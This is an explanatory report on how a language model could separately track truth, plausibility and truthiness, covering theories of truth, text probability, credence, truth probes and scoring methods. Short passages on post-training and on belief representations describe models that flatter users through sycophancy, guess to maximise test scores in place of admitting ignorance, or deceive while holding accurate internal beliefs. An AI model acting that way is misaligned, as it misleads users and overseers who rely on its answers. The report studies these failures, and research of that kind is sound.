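# Truth, plausibility and truthiness: how an AI system could track each separately

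## What "true", "plausible" and "truthy" mean

Truth, plausibility and truthiness are properties of statements that usually go together. For example, most of what people write about capital cities is true, matches what other texts would lead a reader to expect, and sounds right. A program that learns from text can therefore track one of these properties in place of another, and nobody will notice until it processes a statement on which they differ.

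"Stephen Colbert invented the word 'truthiness'" is such a statement. It is false, but writers repeat it, and it sounds right because "truthiness" sounds like a joke and Colbert is a comedian. He used the word on October 17, 2005, in the first episode of his satirical news show, *The Colbert Report*. When visitors to the website of the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster (2006) voted it word of the year, the company's press release described it as a word Colbert "first introduced" on the show. But the American Dialect Society (2006), a group of scholars and writers who had picked the same word eleven months earlier, noted that other meanings of it go back as far as 1824. The linguist Benjamin Zimmer pointed to older dictionaries that list it with the sense "truthfulness, faithfulness", so Colbert gave an existing word a new meaning.

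### Truth

Philosophers often trace the correspondence theory of truth to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* begins its history with his definition, which counts a statement as true if it affirms something that is so or denies something that isn't. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell gave the theory its modern form around 1910, in which a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. The encyclopedia's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that Samuel Ramey sings, which is true because the world contains a fact made up of Ramey and singing. Critics have long complained that nobody can fully explain what "corresponds" means.

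Coherence theorists hold instead that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. An objection that goes back to Russell in 1907 is that a plain falsehood can also cohere with some set of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) illustrates it with "Jane Austen was hanged for murder". Coherence theorists reply that only sets people actually believe can count, and nobody believes the set that this sentence fits. (Pragmatists such as Charles Peirce took a different line again and tied truth to what inquiry would settle on in the end.)

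Deflationists think all of these philosophers are looking for something that isn't there. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) covers in detail, calling "snow is white" true amounts to saying that snow is white, and one pattern exhausts the subject:

⟨p⟩ is true if, and only if, p.

The word "true" stays useful because it lets people endorse many claims at once. Someone who trusts Smith can say "Everything Smith says is true" without listing what Smith has said.

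The choice between correspondence and deflation changes very little for someone building a system, because both camps accept the pattern above. "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true if and only if Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, regardless of how many web pages agree. Choosing the coherence theory can change more. If a builder takes the training text as the system of beliefs with which a claim must cohere, truth becomes fit with the text by definition, and an error that everyone repeats counts as true. Some coherence theorists would avoid this result by choosing a better set of beliefs, such as those of an omniscient being, but no builder has that set. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher takes the more practical position that coherence is a good but fallible test of truth, so a system can use it as evidence without using it as the definition.

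The political history of Venezuela makes the sentence about Caracas true, and the physics of the solar system makes "the earth revolves around the sun" true. If these truths share no underlying nature, as deflationism holds, people building AI systems should not expect to find truth itself stored inside a machine. A machine might still have an internal mark shared by all the sentences it accepts, but it would mark acceptance rather than truth, since a machine can accept false sentences.

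In what follows, a claim is true if things are as the claim describes them, whoever believes or repeats it.

### Three questions about one statement

*Intuitive Theories of Truth*, by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, separates three decisions that the everyday word "true" covers: whether a statement can be true or false at all, whether it is true, and whether someone should assert it as true.

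Questions are neither true nor false. Statements of taste, such as "pistachio is the best flavor", arguably aren't either, and philosophers still disagree about moral statements. An AI system that tracks truth therefore needs a label besides true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the label "neither". It counts a statement as true when its probability, given the model's own knowledge, reaches a set threshold, and as false when its negation has enough support. This test is workable, but it sorts statements by what the model believes, and a confident model can be mistaken.

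Whether to assert a statement depends on more than whether it is true. "Birds lay eggs" is literally untrue, since male birds lay none, yet a child who hears it learns something accurate about birds. "These mushrooms kill" may exaggerate the danger of a mildly poisonous species and still keep a tourist from eating one. An employee who has signed a non-disclosure agreement keeps quiet about things that are true. People also let their view of whether a statement should be made affect whether they call it true. Oktar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people knew exactly how accurate a statement was and still reached opposite verdicts on its truth, depending on whether the source meant to inform or to deceive. The "true" and "false" labels a developer collects from the public will probably be somewhat affected in the same way.

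Honesty concerns what a system asserts, and an honest system can be wrong under both accounts below. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty in an AI system as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood it assesses as true. Researchers can apply this definition only when they can find out what the system assesses as true, and often they can't. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) criticizes the usual definition of honesty, saying what one believes, as too thin. It treats honesty as a matter of degree that depends on the listener, so the same act can be honest towards one person and dishonest towards another.

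### Plausibility, text probability and credence

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which can then generate text. Multiplying its predictions together, piece by piece, gives the probability it assigns to an exact string of words: the text probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, break the probability of a string s into parts:

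P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is a message somebody might want to express, g indicates whether they express it grammatically, and the sum runs over every message and both values of g. So a string is probable if people often want to express its message and would choose those words to do it. An ungrammatical string can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more common. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because Earth has only one moon and people seldom write about several.

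Wording causes a further problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" can be the same answer to a question, yet a language model splits probability between them. A wrong answer with only one common wording can then get a higher probability than any single wording of the right answer.

Even if a builder solved that problem and recovered P(m), the probability of the message, P(m) would only measure how likely people are to express a claim. Plausibility is how probable the claim is if one takes the training data at face value, errors included. Hardly anyone has ever written that "ladder" contains two D's, but the claim is highly plausible because the data contain the spelling of "ladder" many thousands of times.

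Text probability is a rough measure of plausibility, and it works best for comparing sentences that are nearly identical. In the tests reported in *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), every model in every setting gave plausible sentences a higher probability than minimally different implausible ones. This result does not hold when the sentences differ in length, topic or vocabulary.

Credence is the probability a system assigns to a claim being true after weighing all its evidence and the reliability of the sources. It can differ greatly from plausibility. Suppose 100 articles discuss the origin of "truthiness", and 90 credit Colbert with inventing it while 10 cite older dictionary entries. Taken at face value, the articles make it about 90% likely that Colbert invented the word.

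Suppose the 90 articles all copy a single press release and so count as one piece of evidence. The probability that such a release would credit Colbert is 0.9 if he invented the word and 0.8 if he merely made it famous. The probability that the dictionary reports would appear is 0.01 if he invented it and 0.9 if he didn't. Starting from even odds, the odds of invention become (0.9/0.8) × (0.01/0.9) = 0.0125, which is a credence of about 1%. The 90 articles barely change the result because they would very likely have appeared either way.

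A system that reasons like this needs to distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the first a communication act, a record that a source asserted a claim, whether or not the claim is true. For example, "Merriam-Webster credited Colbert with introducing the word" is a correct record, and would remain correct even if dictionaries showed that he did not introduce it.

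It seems that no system can skip credence and go straight to the truth, because documents, measurements and camera images are all evidence, and a system has nothing else to go on. But a claim can correspond to reality even if nobody can know whether it does. Jane Austen either did or did not write exactly ten sentences on November 17, 1807, and we can safely assume that no evidence will ever settle it. Some philosophers of the 1930s argued that nobody can get outside their own beliefs to compare them with the facts, and concluded that truth must be coherence among beliefs. Their premise seems right, for machines as well as people, but their conclusion doesn't follow from it.

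A system can therefore hold only a credence, an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, and that estimate can be wrong. The system Bengio and colleagues propose approximates a Bayesian posterior, meaning a starting set of probabilities updated on a body of data. They explicitly distinguish this posterior from the unknown process that generates the data. Too little data, bad starting probabilities or a faulty model of the world will each make the system's estimates less accurate.

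One check on credences is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a calibrated system gives many claims a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are true. Calibration alone does not show that a system can distinguish true claims from false ones, since a system that gave 50% to every claim in a set would be perfectly calibrated if half of them were true.

### Truthiness

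Colbert's script for the first episode originally had the word "truth". Shortly before taping, he changed it to "truthiness" because "truth" wasn't ridiculous enough, and he later explained the new word as "the truth we want to exist". The American Dialect Society similarly defines truthiness as the quality of stating what one wishes or believes to be true instead of what one knows to be true. In this sense truthiness is partly a vice, and Colbert was mocking politicians who trusted their gut over the facts.

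Psychologists use "truthiness" with little of the original satire. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) use it for "subjective feelings of truth". They define a truthiness effect as a shift toward believing a claim, during a quick judgment, because of information that has no bearing on whether the claim is true. One example is a photograph of a politician at a podium, shown beside the claim that the politician is alive. People can show the effect without wanting the claim to be true, and the claim may well be true.

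The narrower sense is the useful one for engineering because experimenters can measure it. In the rest of this report, "truthiness" means how true a statement seems to a person for reasons other than evidence, such as fluency (how easily the mind processes the statement), familiarity or a picture beside it. Truthiness therefore depends on the person and the presentation as well as the words. Familiarity is a borderline case because, where most of what people repeat is true, having heard a claim before is weak evidence for it. Familiarity becomes a problem when it makes a claim seem truer than that evidence justifies.

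Language models can produce truthy statements that nobody has made before. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, but each title sounded like that of a real dissertation.

Truth, plausibility and truthiness agree on the first statement in the table below and differ on the other seven. The truth entries are based on the sources in the last column. Nobody has measured plausibility or truthiness for these statements, so those entries are estimates.

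| Statement | True? | Plausibility | Truthiness | Basis and comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. | True | High | High | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy; familiar and correct |
| Stephen Colbert invented the word "truthiness". | False | High | High | American Dialect Society; often repeated |
| Birds lay eggs. | False, if it means every bird | High | High | Oktar and colleagues; worth asserting anyway |
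| There are 2 D's in LADDER. | True | High | Middling | Kalai and colleagues; rarely stated |
| "Truthiness" came second in the first round of the vote that made it word of the year for 2005. | True | High, if the data include the vote count | Low | American Dialect Society; 32 votes, against 36 for words related to Hurricane Katrina |
| The American Dialect Society voted "crotchfruit" the most outrageous word of 2005. | True | High, if the data include the announcement | Low | American Dialect Society; odd-sounding |
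| Jane Austen was hanged for murder. | False | Very low | Low to middling | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy; unfamiliar but easy to picture |
| Adam Kalai's dissertation was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". | False | Low, if the data include the real title | High | Kalai and colleagues; a chatbot made it up |

### How training produces a language model

Developers begin with a large collection of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the program predict each token from the ones before it by giving every possible next token a probability. Across the whole collection, a training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings, often billions of numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This stage is called pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues describe its product, the base model, as a probability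 distribution over text. The text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and the procedure rewards the program for predicting those too.

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will produce falsehoods even if every training sentence is true, so cleaner text would help less than one might hope. Birthdays are the simplest case because no pattern connects a person to a date. The model should invent answers for at least as large a share of such facts as the share that appears exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of all the birthdays wrong.

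Post-training is the further training that comes after the text-prediction stage. It turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. Often, people or programs score the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

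A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it sounds, so ratings can favor truthiness. They can also favor agreement, which leads to sycophancy, where a model changes or shades its answer to match what the user believes or wants. Scoring against an answer key avoids both problems but introduces another, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". As Kalai and colleagues point out, a guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

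A builder can examine a model's activations as well as its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes at each of many successive stages while it processes a text. One can treat a list of 4,000 numbers as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from those points, in this case whether a statement is true or false. If true and false statements separate along some line through the space, researchers call that line a truth direction.

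The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the probe ranks false items above true ones more often than not. A high score doesn't establish that the probe detects truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that natural text mixes truth with style, topic and how often a phrase occurs, and a probe trained on such text may have learned to detect one of those instead.

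## Whether a system trained on text can represent truth

When a language model trains on the 100 imagined articles about "truthiness", predicting that Colbert invented the word reduces its error nine times as often as predicting the accurate account does, and nobody checks either account against a dictionary. Some critics conclude from this kind of training that nothing inside the finished model can correspond to truth.

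### The case against

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives a full version of the argument. It describes text generation as a walk on a graph. The model picks each next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, adds it to the text and repeats. The same procedure produces both true and false sentences. An operator can make the model stick more closely to its most probable tokens, but that doesn't test whether a sentence is true. On this view, the system is working normally when it hallucinates, meaning that it makes up a fluent falsehood, and its answers are accurate when the probable text happens to match the facts.

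They argue that making the model larger doesn't help, because a larger model only estimates more precisely what people tend to write. Connecting it to a search engine or a database makes its answers look more reliable without adding a mechanism that would make them more reliable.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare human judgment with text generation in seven stages (grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value) and find a gap at each. The gap in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, matters most for tracking truth. A person can notice a doubt and decline to answer, whereas a model that prints "I'm not sure" has, on their account, produced a likely phrase with no internal measure of confidence behind it.

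They call the result *epistemia*, a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. The user feels they have an answer without having judged it. Even a model that answered every question correctly would cause epistemia.

Quattrociocchi says in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". He describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. Even when the models reached conclusions similar to the people's, the models' justifications reflected patterns of language, whereas people drew on facts, past events and experience. This is weak evidence about what a model represents, because a written justification is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the rating.

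The article also calls epistemia a flaw in how people interpret models, while the earlier paper describes it as a feature of the architecture, not a psychological quirk. The claim about people is easier to defend, because readers can mistake fluency for accuracy whatever happens inside the model.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison with people. It includes the human's body, colleagues, instruments and institutions that catch mistakes, but leaves out the model's search tools, its users and the organizations that deploy it. Astronomers gain knowledge with telescopes, which don't perceive anything either, by controlling how they use them and checking the results.

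Cabitza and Colombo also find the graph walk too crude, because each token's probability depends on representations that the model computes from the preceding text. This seems to be the main gap in the argument. A calculator that prints its answer one digit at a time could also be described as moving from symbol to symbol with probabilities of 0 or 1, but that description would leave out the arithmetic.

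### Bullshit

Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage in which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes "bullshit", a word he gave a technical meaning, from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them, while someone who is bullshitting may well say something true but misrepresents what they are up to. For example, a student bluffing through an essay on a book they haven't read wants to seem well read and doesn't care whether a given sentence is accurate.

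The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) applied this idea to chatbots in the paper that the Language Log post discusses. They count any statement made with indifference to its truth as bullshit, which is "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their aims and "soft" otherwise. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it produces sentences that look like claims without intending them to be true. Any intentions it does have come from a design whose purpose is to produce convincing text.

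Hicks, Humphries and Slater grant that convincing text is often true, so a chatbot can be right more often than chance while remaining indifferent to the truth. They are less sure that chatbots produce hard bullshit, which would require treating a chatbot's function of passing for an ordinary conversation partner as an intention. They also say that ChatGPT functions to convince readers of the "truthiness" of what it says, a word they borrow from Colbert.

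### Objective, representation and concern for truth

Both arguments conflate claims about the training objective, what a model represents and what it cares about. The claim about the objective, that training rewards probable text whether or not it is true, is correct for pretraining. Post-training against an answer key, however, rewards correct answers directly.

The claim about concern, that a model doesn't aim to say what is true, may also be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model can represent truth. A con artist who sells forged paintings needs to keep track of which paintings are real. Similarly, a model could have an accurate internal marker of truth and still generate text without using it. Researchers have tried to measure how far post-training produces this kind of indifference.

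The remaining claim, about representation, is that nothing inside the model differs systematically between true and false statements. This claim matters most to a builder, because if a model indifferent to truth does contain a marker that distinguishes the two, the builder can try to read it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that critics are wrong to infer what a system represents from what its training rewards, because a system can meet the same objective in different ways. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in at least some domains. Whether learning to predict text also leads a system to track the truth depends on whether distinguishing true statements from false ones helps to predict what comes next.

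A system trained to predict text can learn to represent truth more easily when writers are consistently reliable or unreliable. Someone who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the earth is flat, so a predictor that detects the first falsehood can raise the probability of the second. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* uses the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

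The direct evidence for this in natural text is thin. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each mention of an event. They labelled about 2.1% of the mentions "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article both had that label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a vote did not take place, the vote is labelled "certain-false". The clustering may therefore show only that some articles mention many things that didn't happen.

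### How much a predictor gains by inferring reliability

Suppose every text contains answers to two factual questions, each with 100 possible answers. In 80% of the texts, both answers are right. In the other 20%, each answer is picked at random from its 100 options. A predictor that has memorized all the right answers is given the first answer in a text and must predict the second. Its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that appears. A lower loss means a better prediction.

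A predictor that ignores the first answer does best by giving the right second answer a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802 and each of the 99 wrong ones 0.2/100 = 0.002. Its average loss is

−0.802 × ln 0.802 − 99 × 0.002 × ln 0.002 ≈ 0.177 + 1.230 ≈ 1.41 nats.

Now let the predictor use the first answer. With probability 0.198 that answer is wrong, which proves that the text is random. The predictor then gives each option 1/100 and has a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.605. With probability 0.802 the first answer is right. The chance that the text is truthful rises to 0.8/0.802, about 99.75%, since a random text is occasionally right by luck, and the average loss on the second answer falls to about 0.029. Overall the loss is

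0.198 × 4.605 + 0.802 × 0.029 ≈ 0.912 + 0.023 ≈ 0.93 nats.

Inferring reliability therefore cuts the loss from about 1.41 to 0.93. If the predictor were given labels showing which texts were truthful, its loss would be 0.2 × ln 100 ≈ 0.92, so one fact provides nearly all of the possible reduction.

As the number of options grows, the gain from knowing whether a text is truthful approaches

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ),

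where ρ is the share of truthful texts. This is largest when half the texts are truthful and zero when all of them are. A perfectly accurate collection of text would therefore give a model no incentive of this kind to distinguish true from false.

### How the toy model does it

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* builds a model small enough to show how a program could make this inference. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with only one layer. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its stated answer, a second subject and its stated answer. Suppose the first subject is "the capital of France", the second is "Churchill's nationality", and the model has memorized the usual answers.

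1. From "the capital of France", the layer adds a vector (a list of numbers) for the expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts a vector for the subject itself.
2. From the stated answer it does the reverse: it subtracts the vector for that answer and adds the vector for the subject to which the answer belongs. If the text says "Paris", everything cancels. If it says "Rome", four pieces remain: plus "Paris", minus "Rome", minus "the capital of France" and plus "the capital of Italy".
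3. The layer rescales its complete vector to a fixed length. A vector in which the pieces have cancelled is shorter, so rescaling enlarges whatever else it contains, including the prediction for the second answer. After "Paris", the model predicts "British" sharply. After "Rome", it spreads its probability more widely.

In symbols, let α₁ and α₂ be the strengths of the two subject vectors and β₁ and β₂ those of the two answer vectors, all positive. The squared length of the combined pieces is smaller after a true statement than after a false one by

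2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

If all four strengths are 1, the pieces have a squared length of 0 after "Paris" and 4 after "Rome".

Rescaling also creates a truth direction. Before rescaling, the component of the complete vector that marks the current position in the text is the same for true and false statements. Rescaling makes it larger for the true ones, so a probe can separate the two using that component alone. The researchers prove that without rescaling, no linear probe could separate them at the point where the model reads the stated answer.

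### What happened in training

The researchers then trained a version that also learns its own vectors and which earlier tokens to use. The training data had 512 subjects and 512 answers, and 99% of the texts were truthful. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the answers, and it predicted them confidently even after a false statement. True and false texts became separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false statement.

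Separation still emerged, though more slowly, when 99.9% of the texts were truthful. It did not emerge when all of them were, which is what the formula above would suggest. But the incentive can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler version, whose vectors and attention the researchers fixed in advance, learned to separate true from false even when trained only on truthful texts.

Small transformers went through the same two phases when the researchers trained them on ordinary English sentences, pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. Each model's training data covered only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

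Llama-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta, is sensitive to context, as the hypothesis predicts. It was about 4.5 times as likely to give the correct answer after two true sentences as after two false ones. The researchers also shifted the model's activations in the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the difference between true and false appears to influence what the model writes.

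Pythia-6.9B is useful because its developers released snapshots from throughout its training. The researchers gave each snapshot a series of statements, all true or all false, and had it complete a final one:

| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of a probe for whether the context was true |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0% | 0.44 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
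| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorization and separation overlap much more in Pythia than in the toy model. The researchers also found no evidence that rescaling produces the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually across many layers. The toy model proves that text prediction can produce a signal resembling truth, but large models probably produce theirs differently.

### Types of speaker

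Real texts contain many stylistic clues, which the toy texts lack. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models use these clues. Web text comes from many sources, none of them right about everything. They hypothesize that a model groups the sources that tend to be truthful into one type of speaker, or persona, which it recognizes by shared features such as a formal style. The model would then infer from the context which persona is writing and continue the text accordingly.

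They tested the idea by training small models on equations from invented speakers. Each arithmetic operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one setup, some speakers were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong, so the model could learn a truthful persona. In the other, each speaker was right about a different set of operators.

When the data contained a truthful persona, the model predicted accurate answers from a reliable speaker even for an operator that speaker had never used. Without such a persona, it predicted false answers even for the most truthful of the new speakers, because the most similar speaker in the data was wrong about that operator. The model also seemed to compute both the true and false answers and then select one. Probes could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%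 of the time, regardless of the speaker, compared with less than 50% for an unrelated answer.

Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful responses to factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary question-and-answer data did not raise the share. Since the model could not have learned the test answers from the training questions, the training seems to have changed which persona it adopted.

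But there are other explanations. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, an increase within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also say that the features that group truthful sources together could be spurious.

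### What the signal may mean instead

A model that seems to have inferred that a writer is reliable may have inferred only that the writer says what reliable-sounding writers say. The two are equivalent in the toy model, because its "true" answer is the one that the training data usually give.

Suppose most of the toy's training texts credit Colbert with inventing "truthiness", and the toy memorizes that answer. If it then processes a text in which a linguist cites an older dictionary, the linguist's answer doesn't match the memorized one, so the toy becomes less confident that the linguist's next answer will be right. Its signal therefore follows plausibility, and follows truth only where the usual answer is correct.

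The worked example hides this problem because its errors are random. They scatter over 99 wrong answers, so the right answer is easily the most common one. Errors that people copy from each other repeat the same wrong answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested training data whose falsehoods were consistent with one another and found that the training objective did not filter them out. Personas don't help either if every source makes the same mistake about a subject, because the model has no truthful speaker to imitate.

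A model may also follow what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) put obvious examples in a model's prompt, such as the plainly false "The Renaissance began in Japan". It then tested the model on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned "sounds true" from the examples would do badly. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and following truthiness, with no steady improvement. A builder therefore can't assume that more pretraining will fix the problem, or that a result from one snapshot of a model will hold for the next.

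### What a builder would have to show

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They leave open whether any language model has a representation that meets them. They think that if none does, talking about a model's beliefs would probably not be very useful.

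A representation of truth is accurate if it correctly classifies claims about which the model ought to have true beliefs. A builder can test this only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes whose accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

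Such failures are one reason for requiring coherence. If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false and a paraphrase as true. It should also mark "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as true exactly when it marks "Proust was a French author" as true. A builder can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system can't give a 90% probability to both "even" and "odd". Coherence is too weak on its own, because a representation of what most Westerners believe passes this kind of test about as well as a representation of truth does.

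Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without uniformity, a builder who has tested a probe on geography can't trust it on medicine, where the answers may be unknown. The evidence is mixed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions change with the layer, the task and the instructions, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found both general and subject-specific directions. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement that better reading methods could make easier to meet.

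The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. To test this, a builder can alter the representation and see whether the output changes as expected. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a builder pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, the representation was probably guiding the answer. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* warns that the most general truth directions may have no causal effect on whether a model's output is truthful. Use is also hard to test broadly because true beliefs help a deceptive system as much as an honest one, so better information does not always lead to more truthful text.

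The toy model meets only some of these conditions. It uses its signal, and the signal is accurate as long as the common answer is the right one. The model's four-token texts contain no "not" or "and", so we can't tell whether the signal is coherent in the required sense. The experiments with English sentences covered one kind of fact at a time, so they did not test uniformity.

A representation that met all four conditions could still be wrong about Colbert. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on suitable test questions, because a believer can hold false beliefs. A model trained on 90 copies of the same mistake about Colbert may well represent it as true.

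## Estimating how plausible a claim is and how likely it is to be true

A builder who can't read a model's activations can still use the text it generates and, for some models, the probability of each token. To get a number for a claim from these outputs, the builder can compute the probability of the claim's text, ask the model whether the claim is true, ask it for the percentage chance that the claim is true, or sample many answers and see whether they agree. The claim that Stephen Colbert invented the word "truthiness" is a good test of all four methods because it is plausible but false.

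### Text probability

The product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. For a string s of N tokens that follows a context x, such as a question,

log P(s | x) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x).

This sum penalizes longer sentences. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a four-token sentence has a probability of 1 in 16 and a twenty-token sentence about 1 in a million, although neither contains a surprising word. The usual correction is to divide the sum by N. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this average but acknowledges that it has little theoretical justification.

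Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth, a date, has 0.02, the average log-probability is −0.44. A two-token answer with 0.5 for each token averages −0.69, so averaging ranks the long sentence higher, even though its total probability is about 1% and the short answer's is 25%.

Dividing by N doesn't correct for competition between paraphrases such as "computer" and "PC". In another example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 has to choose the most populous nation in North America. It picks "USA" when the options are "USA" and "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it picks "Canada", which is a worse answer but more common wording.

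Their correction divides the probability of an answer y by the probability of the same words without the question:

P(y | x) / P(y | x₀)

Here x₀ is a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase is improbable after both the question and the lead-in, so its rarity largely cancels, and the ratio measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing the option with the highest ratio gave the right answer to 66.7% of a set of commonsense questions, compared with 61.0% for raw probability and 57.4% for the length-corrected average. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the average scored 77.2%, raw probability 57.6% and the ratio 53.5%. A builder therefore needs to test the corrections on the kind of claim the system will handle.

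*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes a more direct remedy, which is to add the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning and compare the totals. Nobody can list every wording, but sampling can find the common ones.

Even a perfect total would be only a rough guide to plausibility. But Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that text probability often separates plausible from implausible sentences better than it separates grammatical from ungrammatical ones. They tested only base models, because post-training changes token probabilities. A builder who wants to know what the training data make plausible should also use a base model.

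A base model would probably give the Colbert sentence a much higher probability than the same sentence with another comedian's name. That difference would correctly measure plausibility, but it would not be evidence of who coined the word.

### Asking the model

A builder can also ask the model whether a claim is true. In the method called P(True), the prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and the score is the probability of the token for "True". Paraphrases of the claim no longer split the probability, since only the two options matter. A claim that people rarely write down, such as "There are 2 D's in LADDER", has a low text probability but can still get a high P(True) score.

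*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on early models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores were well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them. Models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, which made those answers harder to judge. Models judged an answer better when they were first shown several of their other answers.

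P(True) is still the probability a model assigns to a piece of text. Kadavath and colleagues ask whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world", and a popular myth is accepted almost by definition. If most of the training data credit Colbert, "True" is the likely continuation.

Asking a chatbot for a percentage is simpler still, and it works even when the developer hides the token probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early work in which researchers trained GPT-3 to state figures such as "61%", and cites results suggesting that these figures imitate how people write about confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) raises much the same objection to stated percentages as Quattrociocchi and colleagues raised to the phrase "I'm not sure".

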